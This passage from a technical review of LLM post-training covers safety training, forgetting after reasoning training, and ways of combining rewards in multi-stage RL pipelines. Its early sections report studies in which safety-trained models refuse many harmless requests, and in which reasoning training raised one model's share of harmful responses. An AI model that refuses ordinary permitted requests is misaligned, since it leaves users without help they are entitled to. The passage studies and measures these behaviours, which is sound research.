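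The full method lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge from 65.5 to 64.8, and slightly raised the averages of the other two sizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety score, which used neither reasoning data nor projection, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 61.8. Xie and colleagues recorded a far larger fall, to 18.5, after fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. The models and tests differ, but a gap this wide suggests that training on the policy's own responses avoids much of the damage.

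### Refusing harmless requests

Reasoning tests do not detect over-refusal, so researchers usually measure it with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as those in XSTest. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B complied with all such requests before safety training, but with only about half after training on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal or STAR-1. After training with R1-ACT, which teaches the model to decide whether a request is harmful before responding, it complied with 81.2%.

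Models also need few examples to learn to refuse. Training on ten raised the average safety score from 38.3 to between 88 and 98, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues infer that the model already knew which requests were harmful and needed only a cue to act on that knowledge. But the models trained on ten examples also refused many harmless requests, avoiding over-refusal on XSTest only 30% to 52% of the time. The model trained on ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, scored 43.8%. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this over-refusal and conclude that ten examples were nearly enough.

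Sun and colleagues compared several safety-trained models with 7 billion parameters. The first column below shows the average share of harmless requests that each model refused across three test sets, and the second shows its average result on two safety tests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
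| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22.3 | 96.1 |

The harmless prompts in the last row come from FalseReject, a collection of innocent requests that sound risky. The policy earns its reward by recognising that a request is safe and answering it well. Training on these prompts cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by about three points, a good trade-off for most developers. The policy still refused harmless requests almost five times as often as the starting model, including 39% of those in FalseReject's test set.

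The safety scores that Sun and colleagues report alongside their reasoning tests match those of the version trained without harmless prompts. The model that kept its reasoning almost intact therefore appears to be the one that refused 47.7% of harmless requests. The paper reports no reasoning scores for the version that refused 22.3%.

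## Does training for reasoning weaken safety and instruction following?

Training a policy on mathematics or code can make it less safe and worse at following instructions, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The losses tend to be largest when the policy imitates another model's solutions. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts usually does less damage and sometimes improves other skills, but it can also cause forgetting.

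### An early example

In 2024, while developing Eurus, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B on different selections of data. One of their tests was IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

| Fine-tuning data | Coding | Mathematics | Logic | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and general data | 44.9 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
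| Reasoning data only | 37.3 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 17.4 |
| General data only | 31.2 | 33.5 | 65.3 | 43.6 |

The model trained only on reasoning data scored 26.6 points lower on IFEval than the one trained on both reasoning data and general conversations, and only 2.4 points higher in logic. But adding reasoning data to the general conversations left the IFEval score almost unchanged. The three models come from separate runs, and Yuan and colleagues give no IFEval score for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning. The reasoning-only model's score of 17.4 may therefore mean that it never learned to follow instructions, rather than that it lost the ability.

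Other specialised models of the time had the same weakness. The OpenMath models, which were fine-tuned on mathematics, scored 15.0 on IFEval with 7 billion parameters and 15.7 with 70 billion. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 44.4.

### Following instructions while doing mathematics

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with one to three added instructions, such as answering in fewer than 500 words or without commas. A response passes only if it follows all of them, whether or not its answer is correct. The best model, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.7% of the time. Adding the instructions also lowered its share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

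Low scores alone don't show that reasoning training caused them, so Fu and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models themselves. They used either fine-tuning on 18,000 correct solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the results for the two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which was already specialised in mathematics.

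| Training | General model, instructions | General model, mathematics | Maths model, instructions | Maths model, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.9 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 | 7.9 | 32.6 |

Fine-tuning halved the general model's score, from 67 of the 420 problems to 33. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 44. The specialised model's score was already low and dropped by at most eight problems, which could be chance. The study's two smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, dropped by at most nine. The evidence of a real loss therefore comes mainly from one model, which already followed instructions poorly before this training.

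### The same mathematics, taught in two ways

A stronger starting model gives a clearer comparison. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. For fine-tuning, they used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, written with or without its long "thinking" stage. For reinforcement learning, they used the same problems and rewarded correct answers.

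| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned, with thinking | Fine-tuned, without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

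Fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score by about 27 points, while reinforcement learning did not lower it. Every run trained on mathematics, so the subject alone can't explain the drop. Long reasoning can't explain it either, because the score fell just as much for the model trained on solutions without long reasoning.

Some of the damage is probably to the form of the answers. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no verdict, so a score of 2.3 is far below chance and suggests that the model rarely answered in the required form. Huan and colleagues also had the models write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, then checked which tokens the original model would have ranked differently. They found 158 in the fine-tuned model's response and 14 in the response of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit carried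 over from mathematics.

Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 existing reasoning models, and those trained by reinforcement learning again transferred better to other tasks. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs because the models also differed in their training data and base models.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning harms instruction following, possibly because they used different tests. MathIF adds instructions to mathematics problems, and the policy had been rewarded only for correct answers on that kind of prompt. IFEval uses ordinary requests. A policy could learn to neglect instructions in mathematics and still follow them elsewhere. Huan and colleagues also used a model twice as large as the largest one Fu and colleagues trained.

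### Safety after harmless training

There is less direct evidence on safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models of several sizes on GSM8K's school math problems, with settings from mild to aggressive. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower its responses scored for both safety and helpfulness. Larger models' scores fell less. These are average reward scores and do not show how often a model stopped refusing harmful requests.

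The safety tax experiments by Huang, Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Reasoning training more than tripled one Qwen model's share of harmful responses before the researchers added any safety data. They had trained it with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the method that lowered IFEval scores the most.

The model had probably lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than its ability to recognize them, since Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a smaller related model refuse again. Neither result shows whether reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data would have preserved refusals, as it preserved instruction following in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

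### Why the training method may matter more than the subject

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. Most problems have many acceptable solutions. Reinforcement learning builds on the policy's own successful attempts, so it moves the policy towards correct solutions that the policy was already likely to produce. Fine-tuning moves the policy towards solutions written by an outside author, even if the policy was very unlikely to produce them.

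They measure this movement on prompts from the new task:

drift = average over prompts of Σ P₀(y) × ln(P₀(y) / P(y))

Here P₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, P(y) is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all responses. This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the KL penalty in RLHF. It is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving responses that the starting model often gave.

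Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on outside solutions each raise its accuracy to 99%. Ideal reinforcement learning keeps the four-to-one ratio between the methods, giving 79.2% for A and 19.8% for B, with a drift of 1.6. If the outside solutions all use method B, fine-tuning might give 1% for A and 98% for B, with a drift of 3.2. The two models are equally accurate, but the fine-tuned one has largely unlearned method A.

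Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier performance on six unrelated tests, including IFEval. The gap was widest for mathematics. Drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, where the researchers could measure drift more precisely, the figure was 96%, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change.

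Further experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it keeps drift low. The image classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Because each image had several correct labels, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

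Another experiment on the chemistry questions tested whether learning from mistakes protects old skills. A simple form of reinforcement learning that only reinforces correct answers did about as well as GRPO, the standard algorithm in these studies, which also makes wrong answers less likely. SimPO, trained on stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside the policy, behaved like fine-tuning. Training on a preference dataset written by other models may therefore cause more forgetting than training on the policy's own attempts, even if every label is right.

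The theory is less complete than the experiments. The proof that reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution assumes a right-or-wrong reward and an idealised set of possible policies. It also uses the KL divergence in the reverse order, which predicted the classifier's forgetting slightly less well (93%). Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why drift on a new task damages skills the task never uses.

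### What later experiments found

Work from 2026 largely confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but casts doubt on the explanation and on any claim that it prevents forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning in robot-control models that learned a series of tasks, severe forgetting returned. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical reason in a simple classifier. Even when every example is correct, fine-tuning also fits the style of the examples, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness gives the model no incentive to prefer one correct style to another. The proof covers one-token answers and a linear model, so its relevance to long solutions is uncertain.

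Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case that fits the drift explanation poorly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer science questions, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The final model kept more of its old skills than the fine-tuned one, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. It also still used 68% of the attention heads that the original model had relied on for the task, compared with 52% after fine-tuning alone. But they measured drift on old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Reinforcement learning also started from the fine-tuned model, so it may have repaired earlier damage rather than prevented it.

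*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against the optimistic view. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model can seem to remember a task it had already seen in pretraining.

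| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five tasks, each tested just after training on it | – | 62.8 | 59.3 |
| The five tasks, tested at the end | – | 40.3 | 48.5 |
| Eleven outside tests | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 |

Reinforcement learning caused about half as much forgetting as fine-tuning, but scores still fell by 10.9 points on the trained tasks and 6.4 points on the outside tests. Training on five narrow tasks in a row is a harsher test than training on a single task, as most other studies do.

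Luo and colleagues argue that drift on the new task is the wrong quantity to control, because it predicts forgetting only when old and new tasks are similar. They prove a limit based on drift on the old task:

largest possible loss = B × √(H/2 × drift per token)

B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of a response in tokens. With rewards from 0 to 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, a drift of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.01, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of rewards, so the formula doesn't exclude any loss. The formula shows that staying very close to the old behaviour is enough to prevent forgetting, but a model that has moved further has not necessarily forgotten anything. It is therefore compatible with the result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues.

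An ordinary KL penalty on the new task did not reliably prevent forgetting across the three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tested, though in the 4-billion-parameter model it reduced forgetting on the trained tasks from 10.9 to 6.5 points. Their own method did better. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. The model finished with averages of 67.3 on the five tasks and 64.3 on the outside tests, above where it had started, but its score on questions about real-world scenes fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

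### When reasoning training helps

Training on reasoning in one subject can also improve other skills. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the coding score by 10.9 points and the score for answering questions in conversation by 18.2. The base model had little training in answering questions, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer. That part would still help users, but it wouldn't show that training on mathematics improves conversational skill.

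Training on reasoning can also improve a reward model's judgement of conversations. Yuan and colleagues trained one version of their reward model only on reasoning pairs. It scored 67.2 for agreement with people's choices on MT-Bench conversations, while UltraRM, a reward model trained on general preferences, scored 56.0. The comparison is loose because the two have different base models, and the base of the reasoning-trained model had already been trained on general conversations. On AutoJ, UltraRM scored slightly higher, 59.9 to 58.7.

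Training for reasoning improves safety most clearly when the model learns to reason about the request itself. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter policy lightly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests, written by DeepSeek-R1. Some examples were imperfect, but the aim was to teach the form of reasoning while keeping the policy's responses varied enough for reinforcement learning to improve. After reinforcement learning, the policy reasoned at greater length about ambiguous requests. It also balanced safety against needless refusals better than versions trained without reasoning, or with further fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. The researchers matched the prompts and the amount of computation in these comparisons, so the advantage probably comes from the method. The result doesn't show that training a model to reason about algebra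 would make it safer, because this policy practised the same judgement it was tested on.

### What separates gains from losses

Broad data is the most dependable protection. General conversations prevented the low IFEval score in Eurus, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its old predictions on the pretraining data works better than training on that data again. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting but takes many more steps, while using pretraining data lets developers train quickly at a high rate.

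Safety declined less in larger models after training on school mathematics, but size can't replace broad training data. The 70-billion-parameter OpenMath still followed instructions poorly, and the Qwen model whose harmful responses more than tripled has 32 billion parameters.

The reward determines which skills training reinforces. Kim and colleagues rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests alongside safe answers to harmful ones. Most of the mathematics experiments gave no reward for following instructions. Fu and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning from the final answer. With the general 7-billion-parameter model, this raised instruction following from 10.5% to 14.5%, close to its original level, but lowered the average mathematics score from 28.4 to 24.8. It made almost no difference to the models already specialised in mathematics. Rewarding the model for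 following the instructions themselves would be a more direct remedy, and a program could compute that reward for constraints like those in MathIF.

Reasoning before answering can help or harm safety and instruction following. It lets a model consider whether an ambiguous request is safe, but a long solution also separates the user's instructions from the final answer. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions 19.1% of the time and averaged 28.7 in mathematics. With about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8. Instruction following declined unevenly between those limits, and most of the differences amount to only a few of the 420 problems.

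A test without any training gives stronger evidence that distance matters. Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. Qwen3-32B then followed them 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, while its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model's weights had not changed, so at least some of its failures came from neglecting instructions it could follow.

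## How are the signals combined in one training pipeline?

A developer who wants one model to handle conversation, mathematics, code and safety has to combine several kinds of reward in one set of weights. They can train on all the domains together or one after another, or train a specialist model for each domain and combine the specialists afterwards.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | Where skills can interfere | How to detect it |
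|---|---|---|---|
| All domains together | The data mixture and the training settings | Within each update, when domains pull the weights in different directions | Retrain with one kind of data left out |
| One domain after another | The algorithm, while data and settings change at each stage | Between stages, when a later reward favours what an earlier one discouraged | Test every skill after every stage |
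| Specialists, then one model | The finished specialists | In the final model, which has to imitate several teachers | Compare the final model with each specialist in its own domain |

None of the projects below compares all three signals on the same model and data, and the newer projects mix the signals. All of the projects first have to handle rewards in different units.

### Putting rewards on one scale

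A unit test returns 0 or 1, while a Bradley–Terry score is unbounded and may be −3 or 12. If a developer adds the two without rescaling them, the learned score usually determines which response gets the higher total reward.

Most of the recipes in this section use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

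A positive advantage makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose four solutions to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Four chat responses with learned scores of 12, 8, 8 and 8 get the same advantages. Prompts with different kinds of reward can therefore share a batch.

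However, scores of 8.1, 8, 8 and 8 also give advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

Some prompts need two rewards at once. A bad summary can respect a limit of 300 words, and a good one can exceed it. For this case, Wang, Lee and colleagues combined a pass-or-fail check with a learned score in Nemotron-Cascade:

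reward = 1 + σ(normalised learned score), if the response passes the check

reward = 0, if it fails

They normalise the learned score within the group, as in the advantage formula, then apply σ to map it to between 0 and 1. In this invented example, the learned scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.3.

| Summary | Within the limit? | Learned score | Plain sum | Combined reward | Advantage |
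|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 2 | 3 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| B | Yes (1) | −3 | −2 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| C | No (0) | 9 | 9 | 0 | −0.99 |
| D | No (0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.99 |

The plain sum ranks C first even though C exceeds the limit. The combined reward ranks every summary within the limit above every summary that exceeds it, and uses the learned score only to rank the summaries within the limit.

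The balance between the two signals still shifts during training, because GRPO normalises the combined reward again. In the table, A's advantage exceeds B's by a little under 0.4. If all four summaries had met the limit and kept their learned scores, the check would no longer separate them, the standard deviation would shrink, and A's advantage would exceed B's by 1.1, about three times as much. The learned score therefore gains influence as the policy learns to follow instructions, even though the formula stays the same.

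Penalties can backfire for the same reason. To stop the model from switching languages mid-reasoning, Wang, Lee and colleagues gave mathematics responses that did so a reward of −1. In code, this penalty hurt performance, so they gave 0 instead. They think the harm probably came from groups with no correct program. If three programs are wrong and a fourth response mixes languages, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and each wrong program gets an advantage of +0.58.

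Learned scores can also contain outliers. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the researchers normalised the scores and passed them through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. The best checkpoint before training collapse then came at step 950 instead of step 550. The policy's score on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat requests marked by a language model, rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With their 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without this step.

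### All domains at once, with the model as its own judge

Joint training normally needs a separate reward model for prompts whose answers no program can check. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model both to answer and to judge. Each batch contains three kinds of data, each with its own source of reward.

- For a reasoning problem, a program checks the model's answer.
- For preference data, the model scores a set of existing responses, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the known one.
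- For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight responses and then scores them itself. Those scores become the rewards.

The reward for judging is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the true order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6, it orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ is 1/3. τ ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The first 100 training steps excluded the open-ended instructions so that the model could learn to judge before it trained on its own judgments.

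They then varied the mixture for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The mathematics column shows the average score on six tests, and a dash marks a score they do not report.

| Preference : reasoning : instructions | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| 1:2:1 | 42.6 | 35.1 | – |
| 2:1:1 | 42.9 | 34.9 | – |
| 3:1:1 | 42.1 | 35.8 | – |
| 1:1:0 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
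| 1:0:1 | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| 0:1:1 | – | – | 62.4 |

The equal mixture did best overall, with the highest conversation score and a mathematics average within 0.1 points of the best. Leaving out a kind of data hurt scores far more than changing its share. The conversation score fell by 13 points without instructions, and the mathematics average fell by 7 without reasoning problems. Among the four mixtures that contain all three kinds of data, the mathematics average varied by less than a point.

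These ratios describe the makeup of the data, not how much each part affects the weights. Lu and colleagues removed the usual correction for response length from the loss, so a long solution contributes more to an update than a short chat reply. Training on an equal mixture can therefore still favour reasoning.

The model needed preference data to judge well. Without it, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, not far above the untrained base model's 57.2. On the safety pairs, it scored 61.4, below the base model's 65.8. A model trained on its own verdicts apparently doesn't become a good judge unless something outside it corrects them.

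Lu and colleagues also claim that reasoning data improves judgement, because the 1:1:0 model beat a separate generative reward model trained only on preferences by 85.2 to 83.6 on RewardBench. The evidence is thin, because the mixture without reasoning problems reached 84.7, so most of the advantage appeared without them. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the separate reward model scored higher, 86.8 to 84.9. The abstract also reports the 85.2 alongside results from the equal mixture, but the paper gives no RewardBench score for that mixture.

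As a policy, the unified model beat one trained with the separate generative reward model by 2.5 to 5.3 points in conversation across four settings with different starting models. In mathematics, it led by 3.0 points in the main experiment, but the differences in the other three settings were 1.0, 0.2 and −0.2 points. The unified model's training also included preference data that the other policy's did not, so the gains might come from the extra data rather than from merging the two roles.

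The judge also changes throughout training and misses the same errors as the policy, so rising self-assigned scores are not evidence of progress. Outside tests are therefore more important here than with a frozen reward model.

### One domain after another

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, from December 2025, trains on one domain at a time, partly because some domains take much longer to check than others. A program checks a mathematical answer almost instantly, but running a batch of code against its tests takes minutes, and a mixed batch has to wait for the slowest check. Separate stages also allow different settings for each domain. Wang, Lee and colleagues argue that joint training gives worse results too, but they did not run a joint version on their own data.

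After supervised fine-tuning, the pipeline has five stages of reinforcement learning, all with GRPO and no KL penalty.

1. **Human feedback.** The 72-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the 82,000 pairs described earlier, scores the responses. The researchers excluded mathematics and competitive programming, where they trusted the reward model less than a program. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in lowered the score on AIME 2025 by 2%.
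2. **Instruction following.** A program checks the constraints. For models that always reason before answering, the reward also includes the learned score, through the formula above.
3. **Mathematics.** The reward is 1 if the final answer is right.
4. **Code.** The reward is 1 if the program passes every test.
5. **Software engineering.** The model repairs a fault in a real project, and another language model estimates how closely the repair matches the human one.

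The researchers tested the model after every stage. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter version that always reasons. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults.

| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| Human feedback | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
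| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Code | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software engineering | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

Training on human feedback with the learned reward model raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points, compared with 2.9 points from the coding stage, even though it used no competitive programming prompts. The researchers attribute this gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which leaves the model more room to finish within its token limit. A better reward model also helped outside conversation. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than training with a 7-billion-parameter one.

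The same stage lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points. The stage's prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model favoured qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage raised the IFEval score by more than it had fallen, but lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.6 points. The other two versions of the model showed the same pattern, so this conflict is probably real. Smaller changes are weak evidence. On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points after the mathematics stage and gained 3.9 after the coding stage, and the researchers attributed most such changes to variation between checkpoints and test runs.

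The score on ArenaHard, which measures conversation, never fully recovered and finished 4.1 points below its peak. Every other score in the table finished within a point of its peak. The claim that later stages rarely harm earlier skills therefore holds for reasoning but only roughly for conversation.

Only the human-feedback stage aims at harmlessness, and four stages without a safety reward follow it. None of the tests after each stage measures safety, so it is unknown whether the model still refused harmful requests after those four stages.

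### Why the next version changed the order

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the pipeline for a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token.

| Stage | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions with checkable constraints | A program |
| 2 | Science questions (55%), tool use (30%), structured output (15%) | Automatic verification |
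| 3 | Mathematics, conversation and prompts from stages 1 and 2 | Probabilities from three teacher models |
| 4 | Conversation, with some safety prompts | A generative reward model that compares pairs |
| 5 | Questions about long documents | A language model acting as judge |
| 6 | Competitive programming | Passing every test |
| 7 | Software repair | A language model's rating, then tests on the running code |

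Instruction-following training now comes before human-feedback training. Wang, Lee and colleagues tried that order in the first project and found it much worse. Yang and colleagues found that instruction training still harms conversation, but that their human-feedback stage barely affects instruction following, so it can come later and undo the harm. The model's score on IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, was 83.1 after instruction training and 82.9 at the end of the pipeline.

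The new reward model may explain the reversal. Wang, Lee and colleagues had predicted that a large generative reward model would handle strict constraints better, and the successor uses one with 235 billion parameters. But the human-feedback stage also ran for about 30 steps instead of about 800 and added a KL penalty, and either change alone would limit the damage. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single order suits every model.

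Their second stage uses joint training on a small scale. They combined three domains because their benchmark scores did not fall and because the responses take similar amounts of time to generate and check. Mixing other domains with long documents lowered scores on unrelated tests, so they trained on long documents in a separate stage. A developer can apparently decide domain by domain whether to train jointly, but has to try the combinations first.

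### Distilling specialists into one model

Even a well-chosen order didn't prevent all the losses. Yang and colleagues observed that training with verifiable rewards often shortens the model's reasoning, which can harm mathematics. Their best mathematics model was in fact the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. A developer could average the weights of such checkpoints, the merging that Lin and colleagues found to leave a slight alignment tax. Yang and colleagues used *on-policy distillation* instead, in which a student model writes its own responses and a teacher grades every token:

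advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. Unit tests and learned scores were used earlier to train the teachers, but they don't have to be put on one scale at this stage because the teachers' feedback has the same units in every domain.

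The stage uses three teachers. The early checkpoint covers mathematics, a checkpoint trained on human feedback covers conversation, and one from the end of stage 2 covers everything trained in stages 1 and 2. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain. All three teachers descend from the same fine-tuned model and share its vocabulary, so their probabilities can be compared directly with the student's.

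Distillation improved conversation quickly. In 52 steps, the student rose from 71.5 to 85.5 on the hard prompts of a newer version of ArenaHard, and from 40.6 to 71.0 on creative writing. Ordinary training on human feedback reached 80.7 and 71.2 after 160 steps. This comparison doesn't count the teacher's training, which had to include human-feedback training first. In mathematics, distillation reached 92.0 on AIME 2025 within 30 steps and GRPO reached 91.0 after 25, a gap too small to show which method is better. The main text doesn't report scores for every skill before and after distillation, so the size of the losses it recovered is unclear.

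Other open-weight models adopted similar methods in 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, states that training for one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier skills. To address this, Z.ai adds a final round of distillation from the last checkpoints of the earlier stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4, distillation from several teachers replaced the stage of mixed reinforcement learning that had merged the specialists.

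| Model | Teachers | Place in the pipeline | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Final checkpoints of earlier stages | Last stage | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Several specialists | In place of mixed reinforcement learning | The teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Three checkpoints | Third of seven stages | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote |

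The survey describes the public account of KAT-Coder-V2, a coding model built by specialising and then unifying, as less detailed. The reports also differ in how much they reveal about rewards. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Step 3.5 Flash reports both name a source for nearly every kind of prompt. Rubrics do not appear among the rewards in either Nemotron-Cascade pipeline.

The choice in the table's last column affects how noisy the signal is and how many computing resources training needs. Suppose the student gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A student that learns only from the token it wrote gets an advantage of 0.59 or −1.61, depending on which one it picked. Comparing the whole vocabulary uses both probabilities every time, so the signal is steadier, but the developer has to handle a probability for every token in the vocabulary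 at each position. According to the survey, DeepSeek needed special engineering for this.

The position of the distillation stage also matters, because distillation can only correct capability losses from earlier stages. GLM-5 puts it last, so it can correct losses from any of the other stages, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 follows it with four more stages whose losses it cannot correct.

Interference persists under distillation, because one student still has to fit all the teachers and the developer still chooses how many prompts each teacher gets. *GLM-5* reports only that the prompts are mixed "in appropriate proportions". The developer also has to decide which teacher should grade a prompt that belongs to two domains, such as a chemistry question with a safety risk. The student also inherits its teachers' faults. If training against a reward model has made the conversation teacher write long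 answers, that teacher's probabilities will favour them, and distillation has no separate reward to correct this.
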